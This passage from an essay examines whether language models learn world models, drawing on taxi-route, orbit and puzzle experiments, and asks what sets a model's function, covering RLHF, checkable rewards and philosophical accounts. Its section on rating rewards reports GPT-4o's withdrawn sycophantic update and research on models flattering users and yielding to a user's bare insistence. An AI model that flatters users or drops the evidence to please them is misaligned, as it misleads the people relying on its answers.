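This is better evidence than a probe alone that the model uses the vector, but it doesn't settle whether the vector relates countries to cities or only words to words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) had already found such regularities in a much simpler system, which learned a single vector for each word from the words around it. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gave roughly the vector for "Rome". By the same arithmetic, Einstein is to "scientist" as Messi is to "midfielder". The way words occur together evidently reflects some of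 the structure of the world, so the same vector could be part of a model of geography or a model of how people write about it.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Researchers can also test for a world model by checking whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, without examining its internal activity. In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this with taxi rides in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented the street network as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each ride became a sequence of tokens giving its start, its destination and every move, such as "N" or "SW". They trained transformers on millions of rides to predict the next move, without giving them a map.

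One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections. Another learned from routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, as they might in traffic. A third learned from random walks. On the usual tests, the top prediction of all three was almost always a legal move, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path in 97% of its attempts between pairs of intersections it had not seen in training.

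But legal moves can be easy to predict. Imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. To find out whether a system is tracking the board, researchers have to look at longer sequences, in which a column might fill up.

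Vafa and colleagues therefore examined which continuations of a route each network would accept. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a system that represents the map correctly should accept the same continuations for both, which they call compression. If two routes reach different intersections or have different destinations, the system should accept some continuations for one and not the other, which they call distinction. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

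They also introduced detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move and let the network continue. They always left a route to the destination.

| Rides used in training | Intersection recovered by a probe | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
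| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The networks trained on shortest routes therefore gave excellent directions until they met a detour. A probe could recover the current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network, but this did not predict how they would handle detours. The network trained on random walks handled them much better, perhaps because its training routes included so many unnecessary turns. But when 75% of moves were detours, each using the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability, only 51% of its routes were valid.

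Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations. Their program added false streets only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. Some of the streets on the resulting map ran east but were labelled north-west, and others would need flyovers. As a control, the team added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that occasional random errors did not fully explain the network's false streets.

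### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they found a direction in the activity that let them tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They then edited the activity to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination, and checked whether the network's next move would complete the journey from the new position. It did in at least one test case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. Requiring only one success per intersection is lenient, but the result is still evidence that the network uses the encoded position.

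The network also encoded the streets, though less clearly. When the team inserted the code for an intersection and then gave the network a move, the code for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. Another pattern of activity encoded the direction of the destination. Removing it left the network's moves legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant places, so it used separate mechanisms for representing the streets and heading towards a goal.

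Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to errors in how the network represents the taxi's position. The network encodes thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so the codes overlap. On a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. The network then predicts a move that would be legal at that other intersection but is illegal at the taxi's actual position. Removing the competing signals reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

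Such rides were common in the test used for the reconstructed map, where the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in the training data. The errors therefore cluster in particular conditions, which may be why random errors at the same rate produced a much better map.

The reply also casts doubt on the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network's activity encoded the right intersection for every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the compression test. The failures depended on how hard the continuations were. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the routes already travelled, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

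This is good evidence that a network can contain a mostly accurate map and still give directions that suggest a bad one. But the evidence comes from the random-walk network, which had the best scores to begin with, and does not establish that the networks trained on shortest routes also had accurate maps. The illegal moves still matter even if the map is mostly accurate, because a taxi following them might not get through.

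Changes to the training can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the Manhattan data to test transformers that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. The researchers used networks with 48 layers and found that adding depth improved performance substantially, while widening the layers hardly helped. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), networks that learned to predict several tokens at once had better compression scores, and a further change to the training helped them cope better with occasional detours. Some of the weaknesses therefore seem to come from particular designs and objectives rather than from sequence models in general.

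### Predicting orbits without the force of gravity

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions would also learn why the planets move as they do. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

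The simulations obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To find out whether the network could apply this law, the researchers fine-tuned it to output forces. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

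They then fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions implied. For one sample of solar systems, the result was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

According to this formula, the force doesn't depend on distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well, and the same search then recovered Newton's law. So the task was possible for a method that started with the right description of the system.

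### The inductive-bias probe

The test with forces is one case of a more general method. A few examples can fit many patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of those patterns over others. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a model of some world should generalise from a few examples in a way that is consistent with that world's states. Their inductive-bias probe fine-tunes copies of a network on many small artificial tasks and compares how the copies generalise. Unlike an ordinary probe, it changes the network's weights.

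One of their test worlds is a line of five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it right (R), moves it left (L) or leaves it where it is. The sequences "R" and "RRL" both end at position 2, while "RR" ends at position 3. To make an artificial task, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, then have it label other sequences. They do this for 100 such tasks.

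The probe first measures whether the network treats inputs that end in the same state alike. "R" and "RRL" should receive the same label in every task, because both end at position 2. It then measures whether the network distinguishes inputs that end in different states. "R" and "RR" should not always receive the same label, because positions 2 and 3 get their labels independently. A network that always answered 0 would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. One that used only the last move would do badly on both, since it would separate "R" from "RRL" and treat "R" and "RR" alike.

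The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet every trained network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because staying still is always legal on the line.

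The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that started with random weights and was fine-tuned on the same tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict moves had not given the network a useful bias towards the state of the board.

The networks did have another bias, being more likely to confuse different states when the same next moves were legal in both. On the line, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, while position 1 rules out a move to the left. The same bias appeared with Othello boards. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reproduce the board, the networks often got some squares wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right.

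### Kepler, Newton and what fine-tuning destroys

Two replies to the orbital study appeared in February 2026, and they disagree about what went wrong. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In their version of the orbital experiment, they left the network's weights unchanged and used a linear probe to read physical quantities from its activity. They report that the probe recovered the way gravity weakens with the square of the distance, including in systems outside the range of the training data. After fine-tuning, this structure largely disappeared, and the network relied on constants such as mass instead of quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance.

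If this is right, the formula with two cosines describes the fine-tuned network and is poor evidence about the original one. The formula would still matter to people who fine-tune networks for new tasks, because knowledge lost during fine-tuning can't help with those tasks. But Internò and colleagues' positive evidence comes from a probe, which shows that the network's activity contained information about the force but does not by itself show that the network used that information to predict orbits.

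In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the original design made Newton's law hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned how the bins were arranged in space (R² of about 0.86). Newton's law depends on distance, so a network that represents distance inaccurately will struggle to learn it.

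They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up as each prediction became part of the next input, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the inputs during training made the networks much more stable.

What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When they were given the last 100, linear probes could recover the shape and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they were given only the last two, the probes could recover the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who discovered that planets move in ellipses, and the second kind Newtonian.

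Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. But Liu and colleagues chose that limit because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which researchers studying an unknown law would not. The experiment was also simpler than the original because each system had one planet and the sun's gravitational strength was the same in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The evidence again comes from linear probes, so it doesn't show whether the networks used the force.

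The networks given more of the past also predicted more accurately. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. So training that rewards only accurate prediction may favour Kepler's description over Newton's, even though Newton's explains more.

The Keplerian network does model reality, since planets move in near-ellipses. It models the shape of an orbit but not the force that produces it. This is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will be next month, but not what would happen if the sun lost half its mass.

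### Structure that fits the task

The encouraging and discouraging results mostly come from tests of different things. Probes and interventions can show that a network contains a map and uses it in some conditions. Detours and fine-tuning test whether what the network has learned still works when the conditions or the task change, and a network that passes the first kind of test can fail these.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the Manhattan network represented intersections with the same legal moves similarly. This limits the errors when the network loses track of its position, because a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. Vafa and colleagues found a similar bias in Othello networks, which confused boards that allow the same moves. One might expect both results from training on next tokens, because a confusion that doesn't change the next prediction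 doesn't immediately increase the training loss.

The small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained did distinguish such cases when later predictions differed. This doesn't contradict the Othello findings, because the distinctions may be present in a network's activity but too weak to guide what it learns from 100 new examples.

The training data also matters. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues applied their consistency tests to two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. The network trained on artificial games did well and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid bad moves, just as the shortest routes through Manhattan never go round the block, so the training data left out odd situations from which a network could have learned the rules.

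A network can therefore learn part of a world's structure, namely the part that helps with the sequences it usually processes, in a form that is hard to apply elsewhere. The capital-cities experiment also fits this description, because one mechanism worked for many countries and failed for many others.

### From small networks to frontier systems

In small experiments, researchers can tell exactly which predictions are wrong because they know every street in the simulated Manhattan and can control every ride in the training data. No study of a commercial chatbot has this advantage. One clear success is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can *never* produce a usable map, and the failures refute the claim that accurate prediction always produces a model that transfers to new tasks.

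These experiments can't show how often either outcome occurs in a frontier system. The orbital network was trained only on positions, while a language model is also trained on physics textbooks that state Newton's law, explain it and apply it to examples, so it may be able to use the law without having discovered it from orbits. Developers also fine-tune their models on long tasks in which things go wrong, which might teach the models to recover from something like a detour. But a language model must handle far more than one borough's streets, and much of the world appears only rarely in its training text.

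Vafa and colleagues tested some large language models in 2024 on puzzles in which three people occupy three seats and each clue rules out some arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were consistent with them, and its compression score was only 0.21. Llama-3 70B solved 98% of the puzzles and scored 0.25. Both models are now old, so these scores are not a guide to current systems, but they show that large models, like small ones, could solve a task without behaving consistently.

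*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) also reports interventions, this time on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced activity associated with Texas on the way to its answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced that activity with activity associated with California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts through an intermediate step, which goes beyond the single relation that Merullo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Medium. But the researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had no complete map of what the model had learned to check the rest against.

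## What is a language model for, and who or what decides?

Williams shows with an example that a language model's answer can be right or wrong depending on what the model is supposed to do. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone has heard yet, and a model asked for the capital of Poland answers "Warsaw". That answer is right if the model's function is to predict what people write, because nearly everyone is still writing "Warsaw", but wrong if its function is to answer the question.

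If Poland moved its capital, the vector that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", would be the same the day after the move as the day before. Looking inside the network therefore wouldn't tell us whether "Warsaw" had become an error. That depends on the model's function, which something else has to determine. It might be the pretraining loss, the ratings or checkable tasks used in fine-tuning, what the developers say the model is for, or what people have settled into using it for. These don't all imply the same answer about whether "Warsaw" would be an error.

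### The job and the mechanism

The simplest standard is the pretraining loss, which, as in the Eiffel Tower example, compares the answer only with what people write. By that standard, "Warsaw" is the better answer until people start writing something else.

One reply is that a model is more than its pretraining loss. Scott Alexander makes this argument in an essay on Astral Codex Ten. He describes two layers of optimisation in humans. Evolution produced brains that can learn, and those brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. (This theory, called predictive coding, is influential but disputed.) In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. Someone who meets a tiger can best predict what they will see and feel next by knowing that tigers pounce, so learning to predict sensations can produce knowledge about tigers.

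Alexander also describes Anthropic research on how Claude predicts the end of a line of text. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, but the phrase "it just predicts the next token" leaves out how the model does it. The model tracks how many characters are already on the line and how many will fit. It represents these quantities as positions on spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves.

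The example is good evidence that prediction doesn't describe the mechanism, but a mechanism doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. A court stenographer may understand everything a witness says and know that the witness gave the wrong date. But the stenographer's job is to record the testimony, so correcting the date would be an error. Similarly, a language model could contain an excellent model of Polish politics and still have the function of predicting text.

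Brains also differ from language models in that the evolution of brains depended on whether our ancestors survived actual tigers, as well as on how accurately they made predictions. Pretraining does not penalize a network for predicting a false sentence about tigers if the passage contains that sentence. Anyone who thinks that functions come from a history of selection must therefore find something else in a language model's history that favoured representing the world accurately.

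### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that fine-tuning can give a language model a purpose beyond predicting the next token. In a 2023 preprint, they distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and the model succeeds or fails at this entirely within language. Ultimate functions are the broader goals the model is supposed to achieve *by* predicting tokens, such as describing a real state of affairs or solving a practical problem.

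Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect several responses to each of many prompts, and human workers rank the responses by written criteria, which usually include truthfulness, helpfulness and avoiding harm. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

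Whether a response about Poland is truthful depends on Poland, not just on what people write about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training gives the language model the ultimate function of making true statements. If a model with this function answers "Warsaw" after the move, it misrepresents the world, even though it predicts text very well.

A model can have the function of stating facts and still often be wrong. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed predator. Their alarm signal still has the function of indicating predators. Likewise, a chatbot that invents half its references could have the function of stating facts but perform it badly.

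The preprint also suggests, more tentatively, that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a prompt that paired several colour words with the numbers computers use to display those colours. GPT-3 then did well at giving the numbers for colours not in the prompt. The right numbers depend on what the colours look like, so the task has a standard of correctness outside language.

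Learning from a prompt is a weaker case than fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research that likens it to a short round of training inside the network's activity. But the standard of success seems to come from the person who chose the examples. If that person had paired each colour word with the numbers for its opposite, the same network would have had the opposite task. So the source of the standard looks more like a user's intention than a history of selection.

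### Pictures and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system trained on pictures of Warsaw does not necessarily have a better claim to represent the city than a system trained only on text about it. Their example is CLIP, which combines a network for images with a network for text. Training on a batch of captioned pictures makes the vector for each picture more like the vector for its own caption and less like the vectors for the other captions. A batch of 100 pictures has 100 correct pairings and 9,900 incorrect ones.

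In this procedure, a correct pairing is just one that occurs in the training data. If somebody captioned a photograph of Kraków "Warsaw", training would push CLIP to match them. The preprint finds no obvious way for CLIP to acquire a function that concerns the world, and so concludes that a text-only model with the right fine-tuning can represent things that CLIP can't.

That conclusion is in tension with another claim in the preprint. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pretraining on transcripts of a board game such as Othello may give a network the function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the transcripts. But recognising dogs is a very efficient way to match photographs of dogs with their captions. If the argument works for Othello, it seems to apply to CLIP too, which would then have the function of recognising dogs. The contrast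 between CLIP and a fine-tuned language model is convincing only if pretraining can't create such functions at all.

Their argument about robots is more persuasive. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software moves the robot. If the robot drops the apple, nothing in the language model changes, so the robot's body gives the model no new standard to meet. By contrast, Felix Hill and colleagues trained a software agent in a virtual room where it looked at unfamiliar objects and received sentences like "This is a dax". It was then rewarded for picking up the dax when told to, so its training depended on connecting the word with the right object.

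In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière add newer robots, such as those running on Google's Gemini Robotics models. Their training combines images, language and records of the robot's movements, and it preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. As both kinds of robot illustrate, what matters is which outcomes change the weights, so a camera or an arm makes a difference only if the training uses it.

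### What changed in the published version

The version that Coelho Mollo and Millière published in February 2026 reaches the same conclusion as the preprint. It puts more emphasis on particular internal states, which must have acquired the function of carrying information through a history of selection. They still call fine-tuning for factual accuracy the "most straightforward" case, and still think that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in games and other domains with formal rules.

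Focusing on internal states raises the question of which ones fine-tuning has shaped. A model may be trained extensively for truthfulness without ever being asked about Poland. Its internal state for Warsaw would then come from pretraining, unchanged by fine-tuning. One could answer that fine-tuning strengthens a general ability to recall facts, including capitals. But the mechanism that Merullo and colleagues found failed for many countries, so we can't assume that a function acquired by answering questions about one subject extends to every other.

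If a model's function depends on its history, two models with identical weights could differ in function. A random number generator could, by luck, produce the exact weights of a fine-tuned chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this accidental twin would represent nothing at first, and that a little further training would begin to change that. Both models would answer "Warsaw", but only the trained one would be making a mistake. Swampman raises the same problem for people, and it is no worse for networks. Such a twin is too unlikely to matter in practice, and when a company copies its model to other computers, the copies share the original's history.

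Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding is relevant but denies that they have solved the problem. A commenter on their summary objects that any meaning in a language model comes from outside, because people write the training text, choose what training rewards and interpret the results. Another commenter asks how a language model differs from the simple controllers that keep a machine at a steady speed or temperature, since engineers also set those up to guide successful behaviour.

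A defender can accept the comparison with a controller, because a thermostat with a faulty sensor can misrepresent the temperature, just as a thermometer with an air bubble can. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be *about* things, not that the model understands them. But the second commenter also points out that in both cases a human judges what counts as success. This objection is harder to answer, because the human judge can be wrong about the facts, such as those about Poland.

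### What the ratings reward

In the usual methods, the developers reward responses that raters prefer but also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. For a simplified case with only two possible answers, the result is

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The raters' odds are the number who prefer one answer divided by the number who prefer the other, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the pretrained model gives "Kraków" a probability of 3%, or odds of 3 to 97. If 90% of raters know about the move and prefer "Kraków", their odds are 9. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the model's odds by 9², or 81, and the probability of "Kraków" rises to 71%.

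If 90% of the raters instead haven't heard about the move, training divides the odds of "Kraków" by 81, and its probability falls from 3% to about 0.04%. The capital has moved in both cases, but here training penalizes the correct answer.

An edible fly feeds a frog whatever anyone believes about flies, but facts about Poland can affect a language model's fine-tuning only through what raters believe and what the reward model learned from the raters. So the same history supports at least three descriptions of what the training selected for: saying what is true, saying what raters think is true, and saying what raters like.

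One reason to choose truth is that the developers ask for truthful answers in their instructions. A company that discovered its raters were wrong about Poland would want to correct the ratings, rather than count the model's prediction of the mistake as a success. But this reason depends on what the developers intended. The history of selection doesn't provide it, because the mistaken ratings changed the weights in the same way as the correct ones.

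The difference between these descriptions matters in practice because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it had become too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

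*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in its experiments rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted the models that gave them more. If people prefer flattery, training models on their preferences will tend to produce it. The study doesn't establish that such training caused the sycophancy in each of the 11 models, since pretraining text also contains plenty of polite agreement.

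OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it considered a fault, although the update may have been an improvement if the model's function was to win approval. OpenAI's judgment makes sense if the company's purposes set the standard, but is hard to explain from the rewards alone.

### Tasks that a program can check

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding answers that a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model in 2025 partly by checking the model's final answers to mathematics problems against known answers and running its code on test cases. For formal proofs, a program called a proof checker can verify that every step follows from the ones before, regardless of how persuasive or appealing mathematicians find the proof.

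Such training tests a model's output against something other than language. A piece of code is text, but whether it sorts a list correctly depends on what happens when a computer runs it. Adding a comment that says the list will be sorted doesn't affect the result. If a model's functions come from selection, this training is at least as good a source of functions that concern the world as human ratings are, and a better one where raters are easy to fool.

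The check can still fail to measure what the developers want. Suppose they want a program that recognises prime numbers and test it on 7, 9, 11 and 15. A program that only stores the answers for those four numbers passes every test but can't handle 13. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what a mathematician had in mind. A checker for a geography quiz will mark "Kraków" wrong if its answer key is from before the move.

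Checkable tasks also cover only part of what people ask for. For example, no test suite checks whether an account of a family quarrel is fair. A single model may therefore be held to different standards in different subjects: tests for code, raters' judgement for medical advice, and little besides the pretraining text for many obscure facts. Such a model, like a kitchen table, may have no single function.

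### A model of appropriate texts

Ruyant starts from norms of use and reaches a very different conclusion. He holds that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts defined by its makers. Its output in a conversation therefore represents an imaginary text from that class, and indicates how such a conversation would typically go if it followed the makers' norms. On this view, the user is taking part in a fiction and the output is a prop, like a stick used as a sword in a children's game.

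Such a fiction can become real when a person adopts it. An engineer's model describes an imaginary bridge until someone builds it, and a generated email is imaginary until someone sends it. But Ruyant thinks that anyone who reads "Warsaw" as a claim about Poland is misusing the model, like the tourist who uses a map of Lisbon in Brussels. He gives three reasons and acknowledges that they may be debatable.

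The first is that tokens are often not units of meaning. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and no part of the world corresponds to "ired". Ruyant argues that tokens must therefore stand for words and pieces of words, because if they stood for things in the world, the makers would be filling their own product with misrepresentations. This may be right about tokens, but whole answers could still stand for things in the world. An encyclopedia article can be about Warsaw even though the letter W in it doesn't stand for any part of the city.

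His second reason is that the training data are texts. He argues that since we naturally take a model trained on data about molecules to represent molecules, we should take a model trained on texts to represent something linguistic. If the makers had wanted a model of the world, he says, they would have trained it on data from the world directly. But people can use texts to learn about things other than texts. A historian who reconstructs the weather of the 1600s from diaries and harvest records produces a history of the weather, not of diaries. Developers also have a practical reason for using text, because there is so much of it. Ruyant accepts that people can draw conclusions about the world by way of language, but he doesn't think the models themselves represent the world.

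The third reason is the name, since the makers call these systems *language* models. The name is some evidence of what they had in mind, but so are their other statements. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, requires them to be honest and avoid sycophancy. OpenAI has also warned users in ChatGPT's interface that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. A false answer to a question about Poland is such a mistake only if the answer was supposed to be true. Ruyant says that vendors may encourage misuse, but if makers' norms decide what a model represents, he needs a reason to count the name and discount the Model Spec and the warning.

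He also appeals to established use, claiming that many people use language models mainly to process language, and chat with them as if with a person only in a playful or practical spirit. The evidence on ChatGPT is mixed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% in the year to mid-2025, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. If established use can set norms, seeking information is becoming as established a use as writing.

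We can also test the comparison with the map of Lisbon by considering how developers treat errors. No correction could make that map useful in Brussels, but when a chatbot gives an outdated capital, its developers can correct it in the next version. They would regard that as an improvement to the same product, as a publisher would if it added a missing street to a map of the right city.

Ruyant himself says that factual constraints help define the class of appropriate texts, along with linguistic, practical and moral ones. If the makers' norms exclude false answers to factual questions, "Warsaw" doesn't belong to the class after the move, and a model that gives that answer has misrepresented its target even on his view. The remaining disagreement would be about whether the model represents Poland or true texts about Poland, which matters to a theory of representation but doesn't change the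 fact that the user gets a wrong answer.

His approach does have an advantage over theories that rely only on selection. One company might use a model in an app for writing alternative history, and another might use the same model, with the same training, to answer questions for a travel agency. "Kraków" is a good answer to a question about Poland's current capital in a story where the capital never moved to Warsaw, but it is a mistake for the travel agency's customers. The rules for using each product can explain this difference, which the shared training history can't.

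### Indifference to truth

If telling the truth is not one of a language model's functions, its false statements may not be malfunctions. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that people should stop calling such statements "hallucinations", a word that suggests a failed attempt to perceive something. They call them "bullshit" instead, in a sense that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who have to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it.

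The three distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also involves trying to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its purpose is to produce text that looks like a human wrote it. Ruyant mostly agrees. He thinks tracking the truth is not one of a language model's functions, so he doesn't regard invented facts as a defect.

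This is an accurate account of the pretraining loss, but it is much less accurate for a model whose fine-tuning rewarded factual accuracy. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, giving true answers is one of that model's functions.

"Indifference" to the truth can also mean either not caring about it or saying things that don't depend on it. The two go together in Frankfurt's examples because what people say usually doesn't depend on the truth if they don't care about it. A machine can be indifferent in only the first sense. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its readings aren't bullshit, because they depend on the temperature. Whether a network cares about anything is a separate and much harder question than whether its answers respond to evidence.

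Anyone can test a chatbot on that second question. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a user could paste in a reliable news report of the move and ask for the capital of Poland. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be ignoring good evidence. If it answered "Kraków", the user could then insist, without giving a reason, that the capital is Warsaw. If the model apologised and agreed, it would have let the user's opinion outweigh the evidence. The charge of indifference to truth would then fit quite well, and the cause could be the ratings that were supposed to make the model truthful.

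## Which errors does training on next-token prediction lead to?

A chatbot that gives in when a user insists on "Warsaw" may have learned to do so from human ratings. Pretraining should cause errors too. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that we can predict many of these from the training task, much as biologists predict an animal's abilities from how it lives. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

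The task of predicting the next token is enough on its own to cause any error that even a perfect predictor would make. Other errors also require a shortage of data, a limited network or too little computation, although the task may still influence which wrong answer the model gives.

### Repeating common falsehoods

People often write that goldfish forget everything within seconds, but experiments have found that they can remember things for months. Suppose that 70% of the passages that mention a goldfish's memory say "seconds" and the rest say "months". A model minimizes its average loss by matching these proportions, so a perfect predictor gives "seconds" a probability of 0.7. If a small network starts out giving it 0.5, making the network larger or training it for longer should make it *more* likely to repeat the mistake.

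*TruthfulQA* (2021) presents a set of questions designed to catch such errors, which it calls imitative falsehoods and describes as "unlikely to be solved by scaling up models". The large models of the time answered these questions much less truthfully than people did.

But 0.7 is an average over many kinds of text. If greeting cards say "seconds" and biology articles nearly always say "months", a perfect predictor will infer the kind of text from the earlier words and give "months" a high probability in a biology article. So we should expect a pretrained model to repeat a falsehood only where writers usually do. The model may well have learned the correct answer too, and fine-tuning can teach it to use that answer in ordinary conversation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that fine-tuning reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy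 theories. The 2021 result is therefore a better guide to pretrained models than to the assistants people use now.

A related error, giving a famous puzzle's usual solution even when the puzzle has been changed, lasted longer. The opening of a famous puzzle is nearly always followed by its usual solution, so recognising the opening is a useful shortcut, like using snow to detect wolves. In one old puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time. If the boat is changed to hold all three, the answer is a single trip.

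*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered puzzles, often giving a memorised solution that no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered hard puzzles to make them trivial and found that when OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original puzzle. These errors come from imperfect prediction that leans towards the more common text. A perfect predictor would generally give the altered solution, because people who write out an altered puzzle generally do so too.

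In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found something similar in probability problems. Eight models averaged 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. People also find counterintuitive problems hard, so that gap may have nothing to do with next-token prediction. But performance fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems, which suggests some of the models' success on the original versions came from recognising the wording.

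### Getting unlikely answers wrong

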